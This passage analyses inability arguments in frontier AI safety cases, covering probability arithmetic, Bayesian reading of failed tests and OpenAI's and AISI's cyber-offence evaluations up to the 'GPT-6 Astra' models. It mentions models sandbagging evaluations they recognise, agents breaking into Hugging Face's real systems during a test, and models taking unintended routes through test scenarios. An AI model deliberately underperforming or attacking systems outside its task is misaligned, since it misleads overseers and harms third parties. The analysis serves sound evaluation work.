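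Being at least 70% sure of the conclusion still leaves up to a 30% chance that the system can complete the dangerous task. Clymer and colleagues used an example threshold of 0.1% for catastrophe. If a developer relied on inability alone to stay below that threshold, its uncertainties about the three premises would have to add up to less than 0.1%, so it would need to be about 99.97% sure of each.

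Real safety cases also have more than three premises. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of calculation to a fragment of Goemans and colleagues' cyber template. The fragment had only seven components, but 95% confidence overall required about 99.3% confidence in each, whether the confidences were multiplied or the doubts added. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which describes the framework the 2025 paper used, calls adding doubts sound "though often highly conservative".

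Barrett and colleagues caution that their figure applies to independent claims that all have to be true, and that several different arguments for the same claim might do better. The improvement depends on whether the arguments could go wrong together. If an evaluator has two arguments for inability, each with a 30% chance of containing a false premise, the chance that both do is 9% if the doubts are independent, but still 30% if one mistake would undermine both. Adams's approach has to allow for the worse case, so the second argument doesn't raise the minimum probability that the conclusion is true.

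A developer can also gain confidence by claiming only that success is rare, not that it is impossible.

A number like 90% still needs a source. Barrett and colleagues tried using language models as the experts in a version of the Delphi method, in which a panel makes estimates and revises them. Using models makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but models with similar training may all overlook the same thing.

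### A failed test as evidence

Instead of treating a failed component test as a step in a proof, an evaluator can treat it as evidence. Let W mean that the system can complete the whole task, and F that it fails the component test. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system can complete the task even though it failed:

P(W | F) = P(F | W) × P(W) ÷ [P(F | W) × P(W) + P(F | not W) × P(not W)]

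P(W), the probability the evaluator gave to W before the test, is 30% in this example. Systems that can't complete the task fail the test 90% of the time. The result then depends on how often a system that *can* complete the task would fail.

| How often a capable system fails the test | Chance that the system is capable, after it fails |
|---|---|
| Never | 0% |
| 5% of the time | 2.3% |
| 20% of the time | 8.7% |
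| 50% of the time | 19% |
| 90% of the time | 30% |

The first row shows the original argument with all three premises certain. Each way a premise could be false raises the failure rate in the first column. In the last row, capable and incapable systems fail equally often, so the test provides no information.

Raising the failure rate of incapable systems would hardly change the result. If they failed every time instead of 90% of the time, the 8.7% in the third row would fall only to 7.9%.

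The number that matters is the share of capable systems that fail the component test. It is hard to measure because, for a dangerous task, there may not be any capable systems to test yet. Evaluators could instead measure it on systems that have completed a similar but harmless task from start to finish. The results might be surprising, as they were for o3-mini, which was much better at writing correct programs than at finding subtle errors in other people's. If capable systems often have gaps like this, failing a component test is weak evidence that a system can't do the whole task.

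### Two missing parts with one cause

Whether failing two component tests is much more convincing than failing one depends on why a capable system might fail. For example, say a capable system fails each test 5% of the time, an incapable one fails each test 90% of the time, and the incapable system's results on the two tests are independent. One failure then lowers the chance that the system is capable from 30% to 2.3%.

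| Why capable systems fail the tests | Chance that the system is capable, after it fails both |
|---|---|
| Unrelated reasons | 0.13% |
| A shared cause behind a fifth of the failures on each test, otherwise unrelated reasons | 0.6% |
| Always the same cause | 2.6% |

If a faulty scaffold shared by both tests is the only thing that makes capable systems fail, a capable system that fails the first test is certain to fail the second. The second failure then slightly raises the probability that the system has the capability, from 2.3% to 2.6%, because an incapable system would have had a small chance of passing. If a shared cause accounts for only a fifth of capable systems' failures, the probability after both failures is still more than four times as high as it would be if the causes were unrelated.

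DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that the model lacked both expert-level stealth and basic situational awareness. Either claim would support the conclusion if the other were wrong, but both could be wrong for the same reason. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* lists an open objection, rated "high", that both claims rest on testing with proxy tasks. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* also found the stealth tests less independent than their number suggests, and objected that DeepMind had not ruled out deliberate underperformance. A model with enough situational awareness to recognise a test could fail both sets of tasks on purpose.

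For each set of results, the reviewers asked whether the results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false, which is a Bayesian question. They answered in words such as "weak" and "moderate" because numbers would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. That seems right for a real case, since Bayes' rule is more useful for showing which questions to ask than for producing a precise answer.

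Evaluators learn more from a second test if they change whatever could have caused a misleading failure in the first, such as the team, the scaffold or the kind of task. Two very different tests of one component may therefore be more informative than similar tests of two components.

### How long an inability claim lasts

Even a well-supported claim that an AI system lacks a capability covers only a particular model, with a particular scaffold, up to a certain date. Such a claim can quickly become outdated. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that scores on capture-the-flag challenges rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November.

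Anyone who had assumed in August that the company's models would still be poor at these challenges by the end of the year would have been mistaken. The second score belongs to a different model, so it doesn't show that a claim about GPT-5 was wrong. It also doesn't show that the newer model could complete a real attack.

According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro says that Google DeepMind sets *alert thresholds* below the dangerous level. If a model stays under the alert threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular test will not reach the dangerous level. This assumption is safe only if the gap between the two levels is larger than the improvement possible between tests.

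The gap also has to allow for better elicitation. For example, if an evaluator considers 60% on a set of challenges dangerous and a model scores 27%, the gap is 33 points. If better prompts and tools could add 10 points, that leaves 23 for improvements in new models. OpenAI's scores rose by 49 points in about three months, and at that rate of roughly 16 points a month, the remaining margin would last about six weeks. Progress is unlikely to be steady, so this is only a rough guide, but testing once a year would clearly be too infrequent.

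For long tasks, evaluators can estimate how often the length of task that models can complete doubles. If a dangerous task takes a skilled person 16 hours and the best model can reliably manage one-hour tasks, the model is four doublings away. That would take 32 months if the length doubles every eight months, or 16 months if it doubles every four.

The AI Security Institute's estimates of the doubling time for cyber capabilities have been getting shorter, which affects claims that evaluators have already made. A year into the 32 months, an evaluator would expect another 20 months before models could complete the task. If they then learned that the doubling time had fallen to four months, they should expect only 10.

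Some changes should lead to a new test straight away, without waiting for the next scheduled one.

| What changes | Premise that may no longer hold |
|---|---|
| The developer releases a new model or trains the old one further | Absence |
| Someone finds a better scaffold or a cheaper way to run the model for longer | Absence |
| A new tool or another company's model can do the missing part | No-substitute |
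| Someone discovers a method of attack that doesn't need the missing part | Necessity |

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* combines both approaches in its example of a hypothetical robotics company that uses an AI coding agent. The company's safety claim lasts three months. If the company moves from Gemini 2.5 to a newer version during that time, it has to check the claim again before the new agent can add code to its products.

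The developer may not hear about every change. Goemans and colleagues suggest watching public leaderboards and technical communities for better ways of running models, but point out that some people have reasons to keep improvements secret. A state might also have a private collection of software flaws that it could use to train a model. Goemans and colleagues address both problems by setting the danger threshold conservatively, so that an unreported improvement doesn't immediately make the model dangerous.

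Retesting is much less useful for a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't take the model back after learning that it has become dangerous. The original margin has to cover every improvement that people might make for as long as they use the model. Showing that it does is much harder than showing that it will be enough for the next three months.

### The prediction that inability arguments would fail

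Goemans and colleagues wrote their 2024 template for an inability argument because they considered inability the "simplest and best understood" reason to think a system won't behave in a certain way.

A few months later, in early 2025, Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reported his prediction along with evidence that tests were becoming too easy. For example, researchers released LAB-Bench, a set of biology tasks, in July 2024, and by September OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75% on finding and fixing errors in laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts.

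These views are compatible, because an argument can be easy to understand and still stop working once models improve. Lawrence Chan of METR told Transformer that developers would then have to argue that a model can't do dangerous things *while they are watching it closely*. This is a control argument, and he thought the field was "not at all" ready to make it.

In cybersecurity, Shlegeris was roughly right about OpenAI. In December 2025, OpenAI said that it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach "High" cyber capability, and it first treated a model as High in February 2026. This means the company had stopped relying on the claim that its models couldn't carry out the attacks it was worried about, though it doesn't prove that they could.

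The prediction was less accurate for the field as a whole. DeepMind published its inability case for Gemini 2.5 Pro later in 2025, but the case did not convince the outside reviewers. In August 2026, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* concluded that inability arguments "will likely no longer be viable" for the most capable systems. It cited the stealth and situational awareness that OpenAI's agents had shown in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. That conclusion is close to what Shlegeris predicted, but it came about six months after his deadline and doesn't apply to weaker models, for which an inability argument may still be reasonable.

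### An objection from safety engineers

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who work on safety assurance, argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI developers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the method their field developed for industries such as nuclear power and aviation. In their view, AI safety cases present a system as safe because the developer looked for problems before release and didn't find any. This problem doesn't depend on how capable models are.

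Aircraft manufacturers test how propellers cope with bird strikes, among other things, but Feakins and colleagues say that aircraft are safe because of the engineering decisions people made throughout their development, not because they don't crash during tests. They want a safety case to cover an AI system's whole life, from the choice of training data to its retirement. They also criticise the part of Goemans and colleagues' template about novel attacks for presenting evidence without explaining why it supports the claim.

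The comparison with aircraft is limited because engineers choose an aircraft's parts and can often calculate how they will behave, whereas a model can acquire abilities in training that nobody planned. The records of its development may therefore provide little evidence of what it can't do, and more of that evidence has to come from testing. Feakins and colleagues expect many of their field's quantitative methods to work poorly on systems this complex.

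Still, information about how a system was developed can make the conclusion from a failed test more certain. In the Bayesian example, a failed test lowered the chance that the system was capable from 30% to 8.7%, if capable systems fail 20% of the time. If the developer had removed most of the relevant material from the training data, an evaluator might reasonably start at 10% instead. The same failed test would then lower the chance to 2.4%.

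In cybersecurity, the development record may be evidence that a model has the dangerous capability. OpenAI says it is training its models to be better at defensive work, and that attackers and defenders often use the same knowledge and techniques. An evaluator who knows this should start with a higher probability that the next model has the capability, and should need stronger evidence than a failed component test to conclude it doesn't.

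## Autonomous cyber-offence: component thresholds and end-to-end tests, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI has inferred that a model lacks a dangerous composite capability because it lacks a component of it, and has used this inference to decide which of its models need extra safeguards. The Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, rates a model "High" for cybersecurity if the model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. A model could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

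### The three-skill rule

OpenAI explains how it applies this definition in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. In the card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model from February 2026, OpenAI says it analysed past incidents that caused severe harm in either of these two ways and found that each had required three skills. It tests each skill with a benchmark.

| Skill | Benchmark | What counts as success |
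|---|---|---|
| Discovering advanced exploits | Professional capture-the-flag challenges | Solving a challenge within 12 attempts |
| Automating an attack from end to end | Cyber Range, a set of attacks on simulated networks | Completing a scenario in at least one of 16 attempts |
| Operating consistently, to scale up the damage or avoid discovery | CVE-Bench, a set of real flaws in web applications | Succeeding on a single attempt, averaged over three attempts |

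OpenAI calls excelling on all three benchmarks "necessary but not sufficient" for High. The argument that a model is below High therefore has this form:

1. Every severe incident demanded all three skills, so a model has to have all three to be High.
2. A model that had one of these skills at the required level would reach the threshold on the matching benchmark.
3. This model missed at least one threshold.
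4. Therefore it lacks at least one of the skills and is below High.

Line 1 is the necessity premise, and lines 2 and 3 together give the absence premise. The argument also needs a no-substitute premise, which it lacks. A model can be High just by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws, and such a model might still do badly on the Cyber Range. Past incidents don't supply the missing premise. They show at most that somebody in each incident had each skill, and a criminal group that can already run an operation may want a model only to find flaws.

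The premise that an attack needs all three skills is also generalised from past attacks and may not hold for AI systems. OpenAI doesn't name those attacks when it states the rule, so outsiders can't check whether each one required all three skills.

### Two models three points apart

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) applied the same rule to GPT-5.2-Codex that December. The company's leadership and its Safety Advisory Group decided the model was stronger than its predecessors but not consistent enough to count as High. Seven weeks later, GPT-5.3-Codex reached all three thresholds. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that this model was High, but treated it as High because the company could no longer rule that out.

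This is a cautious use of a necessary condition, since passing the benchmarks only removed a reason to think the model was below High. As one precaution, OpenAI required people who often used the model for high-risk security work to verify their identity to keep full access.

The two models' results were as follows.

| Measurement | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | About the same | About the same |
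| CVE-Bench | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range, the 11 scenarios in use by December | 8 passed | 10 passed |
| Cyber Range, the 4 scenarios added in February | 0 passed | 2 passed |

OpenAI explained in its discussion of CVE-Bench why it held GPT-5.2-Codex below High, so results on that benchmark appear to be what separated the models. Neither card's text gives numerical thresholds, so it is unclear whether GPT-5.2-Codex also fell short on the Cyber Range. An older model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, passed nine of the 11 scenarios in December, one more than GPT-5.2-Codex, and OpenAI did not treat it as High either.

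OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking met every threshold despite scoring lower on CVE-Bench than GPT-5.3-Codex. If OpenAI used the same thresholds throughout, and GPT-5.2-Codex missed the one for CVE-Bench, that threshold was between 87% and 90%.

A difference of three points is very little evidence for such a decision. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the two percentages correspond to 89 and 92 successes in 102 runs. All three extra successes could have come from a single challenge that GPT-5.3-Codex solved every time and GPT-5.2-Codex never solved. If the runs were independent, a model with a true success rate of 87% would score at least 90% about one time in five.

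Changes in how evaluators run a test can also make a larger difference than this. When Irregular tested GPT-5.2-Codex on simulated network attacks, the model averaged 79% in the December card and 68% in the February card. The two tests used different software around the model and possibly a different selection of challenges.

Even if the three-point difference is real, it doesn't fit OpenAI's reason for the decision. OpenAI said that a consistent pattern of mistakes, even occasional ones, is incompatible with the scaled operations that define High. But a model that succeeds 90% of the time would complete ten similar tasks in a row only about 35% of the time, compared with 25% for a model at 87%. If occasional mistakes show that the 87% model lacks the necessary consistency, they seem to show the same about the 90% model.

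The Cyber Range results are a better reason to treat the models differently. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex passed eight. In one scenario that only the newer model passed, the attacker has to control a machine over an unreliable connection, which takes a lot of trial and error. OpenAI says GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model it had seen do this reliably. This success seems closer to operational consistency than three more successes against web applications.

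The comparison isn't perfect, because one of the older model's eight passes was on a scenario called Leaked Token, which it solved by a route OpenAI had not intended. OpenAI closed that route before testing GPT-5.3-Codex, which failed the scenario. Excluding Leaked Token would make the difference between the two models larger.

### What the benchmarks leave out and what they add

Failing a benchmark that is easier than the skill it represents is good evidence that a model lacks the skill, but passing it is weak evidence that the model has it. Most of the limitations OpenAI lists make its benchmarks easier than real attacks. Its capture-the-flag challenges follow pre-scripted paths and test isolated skills. The Cyber Range has no defences that could detect and disrupt an attack, and its networks contain fewer distractions than real ones. These are good reasons to call the benchmarks "not sufficient".

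They don't show that a model must pass the benchmarks to carry out a real attack. For that, the benchmarks would also have to demand only what a real attack needs, and CVE-Bench demands more. It consists of flaws in free and open-source applications, but OpenAI didn't give the model the source code, so the model had to probe each application from outside. A real attacker could download the code, read it, and practise on a private copy.

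OpenAI's scoring is also strict, counting single attempts because an attacker who makes many attempts spends more and is easier to detect. That reason doesn't apply to an attacker practising on a private copy, so the scoring could make a model look incapable when it would succeed with a few retries.

CVE-Bench also covers only web applications. OpenAI says flaws in web applications have less operational relevance than flaws in operating systems. A model could therefore miss the threshold because it is bad at web applications but still be good at finding flaws in operating systems. This limitation weakens the evidence from a failure as well as from a pass.

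The other two benchmarks can also test for more than an attack requires. The capture-the-flag set includes cryptography, reverse engineering and several other specialities, so a model that excels at one could still have a mediocre overall score. In one Cyber Range scenario, the model has to forge a trusted certificate and redirect network traffic to steal a key. Every model in the February and March cards that attempted this scenario failed, but an attacker facing a real network might find an easier way in.

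A model's rating can depend on the choice of benchmark. GPT-5.4 Thinking did worse than GPT-5.3-Codex on CVE-Bench and passed one fewer Cyber Range scenario. But on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long, multi-stage attacks, it solved five of 11 challenges, according to OpenAI, while GPT-5.3-Codex had solved none. If OpenAI had used CyScenarioBench as its end-to-end test, GPT-5.3-Codex would probably have missed the threshold and been rated below High under the rule. However, GPT-5.4 Thinking's average success rate on CyScenarioBench was only 11%, and Irregular may not have run the two models in the same way.

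### The 32-step range

In The Last Ones, a longer end-to-end test from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a model has to take over a simulated company network in 32 steps. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert 20 hours. According to McFadyen and colleagues, the steps fall into nine milestones and include stealing login details, reverse-engineering software and moving between machines to reach a protected database. The model starts with access to the network, and nobody defends the network.

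AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the end-to-end test. It finished in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

An average of 16 steps didn't show how close Opus 4.6 was to finishing. The average would be 16 if every run had stopped halfway, or if half the runs had finished and the other half had failed at the first step. If every step were equally difficult, a model that averaged 16 steps would finish about 22% of the time. Ten runs with no success are compatible with that rate, since the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 26%.

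Mythos Preview's runs also varied widely around their average. The three complete runs account for 96 of about 220 steps, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps, not much more than Opus 4.6. This suggests the newer model succeeded by sometimes getting past a difficult stretch that had stopped the older one. A small improvement at a few difficult steps can turn no completions into several, even if a model's other abilities hardly change.

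Partial progress gave reason to expect that a model would eventually finish the attack. Models could already do a large part of it, and AISI found that they got further when given more tokens, up to the limit of 100 million. But the average number of steps completed didn't show when a model would finish or how often it would succeed.

Component tests were even less helpful for predicting which model would complete the range. According to UC Today, Mythos Preview's scores on isolated tasks were broadly similar to those of GPT-5.4, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, none of which had completed it. Digital Today reports that on the hardest isolated tasks GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%. GPT-5.5 then completed the range in two of ten attempts, which is too close to Mythos Preview's three to show which model is better at the whole attack.

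AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial control systems. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but AISI pointed out that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. The result therefore doesn't show whether the model could attack industrial equipment. A failed end-to-end test shows only that something was missing, so evaluators have to find out where the system stopped before they can say which component it lacks.

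The failure was also short-lived. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer checkpoint of the same model had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten, up from three. The improvement on The Last Ones could be partly luck. If the two checkpoints were equally good, the newer one would still come out at least this far ahead about 18% of the time. But no model had completed Cooling Tower before, which makes a real improvement more likely. A claim of inability based on the April result would have needed rechecking within weeks, even though Anthropic had not released a new model.

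By then AISI's component tests could barely measure further progress. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on the six longest tasks in the institute's narrow suite, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours. AISI warned that such tasks cover only some of the capabilities relevant to real attacks. Despite its perfect score on them, Mythos Preview failed The Last Ones in four of ten attempts.

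### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

A model reaches OpenAI's second cybersecurity level, Critical, if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, known as *zero-days*, of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

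On 7 August 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that OpenAI could not rule out this level for an upcoming model, Astra. OpenAI based this on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. As with GPT-5.3-Codex, it did not yet claim that the model had the capability.

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test compromised the real systems of the company Hugging Face. This was unplanned, but it showed that models could attack systems outside a simulation. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had reached the Critical level. It also stated that Astra was not involved in the July incident.

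Two kinds of evidence supported the change, the first of which came from benchmarks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says this score may be inflated because the model might have seen some of the flaws in training. The company therefore built a new test from 20 flaws made public between June and August. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, and used two zero-days (previously unknown flaws) that it discovered during the test.

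In one ExploitBench result, Astra completed a task without the part that the test was meant to measure. OpenAI gave Astra the description of a flaw and the patch that fixed it. Astra failed to exploit that flaw, but then remembered a different one and used it to take control of the program. An evaluator who recorded only whether Astra could exploit the assigned flaw would have recorded a failure, although Astra achieved what an attacker would have wanted.

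The more important evidence came from expert-supervised tests on real software. The experts could step in for safety and check the results, but they couldn't suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra had access to the web and could use up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. After 29 hours, it had found several previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's protections. The experts then realised that this version lacked some of the usual defences, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra took less than 12 hours to find a flaw in a hardened operating system and use it to gain full control from an ordinary account.

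In these tests, Astra did the kind of thing that the first part of the definition describes, so nobody had to infer the ability from a list of component skills. That is much stronger evidence than OpenAI had for treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High. By then OpenAI had retired its capture-the-flag and CVE-Bench tests because models had reached the top of the scale. Once every new model meets a necessary condition, that condition can no longer be used to rule out the capability.

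However, two successes are not "many hardened real-world critical systems". Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested the model on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any of the seven in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. For its browser test, Irregular switched off the *sandbox*, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer. OpenAI's experts left the sandbox on in their test, and Astra got past it.

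OpenAI and Irregular may mean different things by "hardened". They also gave the model different resources, and a 29-hour search with 64 assistants could find things that a smaller search would miss. The designation seems a sensible precaution, but the claim that Astra meets the threshold generalises from a small number of targets. OpenAI doesn't say how many systems would count as "many", so it is hard to know what evidence would have been enough.

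### A harder range

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower were weakly defended. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a more secure network that simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, and deliberately left no route for an attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both models had solved it in every completed run, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved it. According to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11.

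AISI hadn't planted a route, so it had no list of required steps to count. The models had to work out their own route, and they did so partly by running experiments and building tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges. Leaving the route open avoids one weakness of tests like The Last Ones, where the designers decide in advance what an attack involves.

But an error in the range's setup let the models reach protected internal services from the start, so they did not need one component capability, breaking into the machines that faced the outside. Mathur quotes AISI's description of this as "a position of assumed compromise", although the models still had no login details. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether they could have got in from outside. AISI plans to test both starting positions separately in the next version.

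Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other ways the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and one of the usual Windows protections, and the models only had to recover a scrambled version of one administrator's password. The network had automatic protection on its machines but no security team. But The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling", and better software or a human guide could improve them.

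### The skill that did not improve

Irregular has tested several of OpenAI's models on evasion (getting around detection and other defences) and on the long attacks in CyScenarioBench. The scores come from OpenAI's December 2025 and later cards and from Irregular's own report.

| Model | Evasion, average success | Long attacks, average success | Long attacks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
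| GPT-5.2-Codex | 49% | 0% | None |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 53% | 0% | None |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 48% | 11% | 5 of 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 27% | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 52% | 59% | 9 of 10 |

Performance on evasion hardly changed over nine months, while the success rate on long attacks rose from zero to more than half. Irregular changed its setup and choice of challenges during this time, so small differences between rows mean little, but the contrast between the columns is too large for those changes to explain.

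Later models completed most of these long attacks without getting better at evasion, so poor evasion was evidently not the reason GPT-5.2-Codex couldn't complete them. An evaluator who blamed evasion in December 2025 would have been right that the model couldn't complete the attacks, but wrong about why. If they had then waited for the evasion score to rise before expecting models to complete long attacks, they would have missed the whole improvement.

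A success rate of about 50% may already be enough for these attacks, or the attacks may not require the kinds of evasion that are difficult for the models. Both explanations are consistent with the average.

Evasion could still be necessary against a network that people are watching. None of AISI's ranges tests this. The Last Ones had no penalty for setting off alarms, and Zero Energy had nobody to respond to them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who said the Zero Energy results aren't evidence that a model could "evade a capable security operations team".

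An attacker might not need to evade detection if it can finish before anyone responds. That doesn't look easy yet on a network like Zero Energy. Help Net Security reports that the median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours, which would give an alert team time to notice and intervene. But the newer model was nearly three times as fast, and many organisations have no one watching their network overnight, so poor evasion may not prevent an attack on them.
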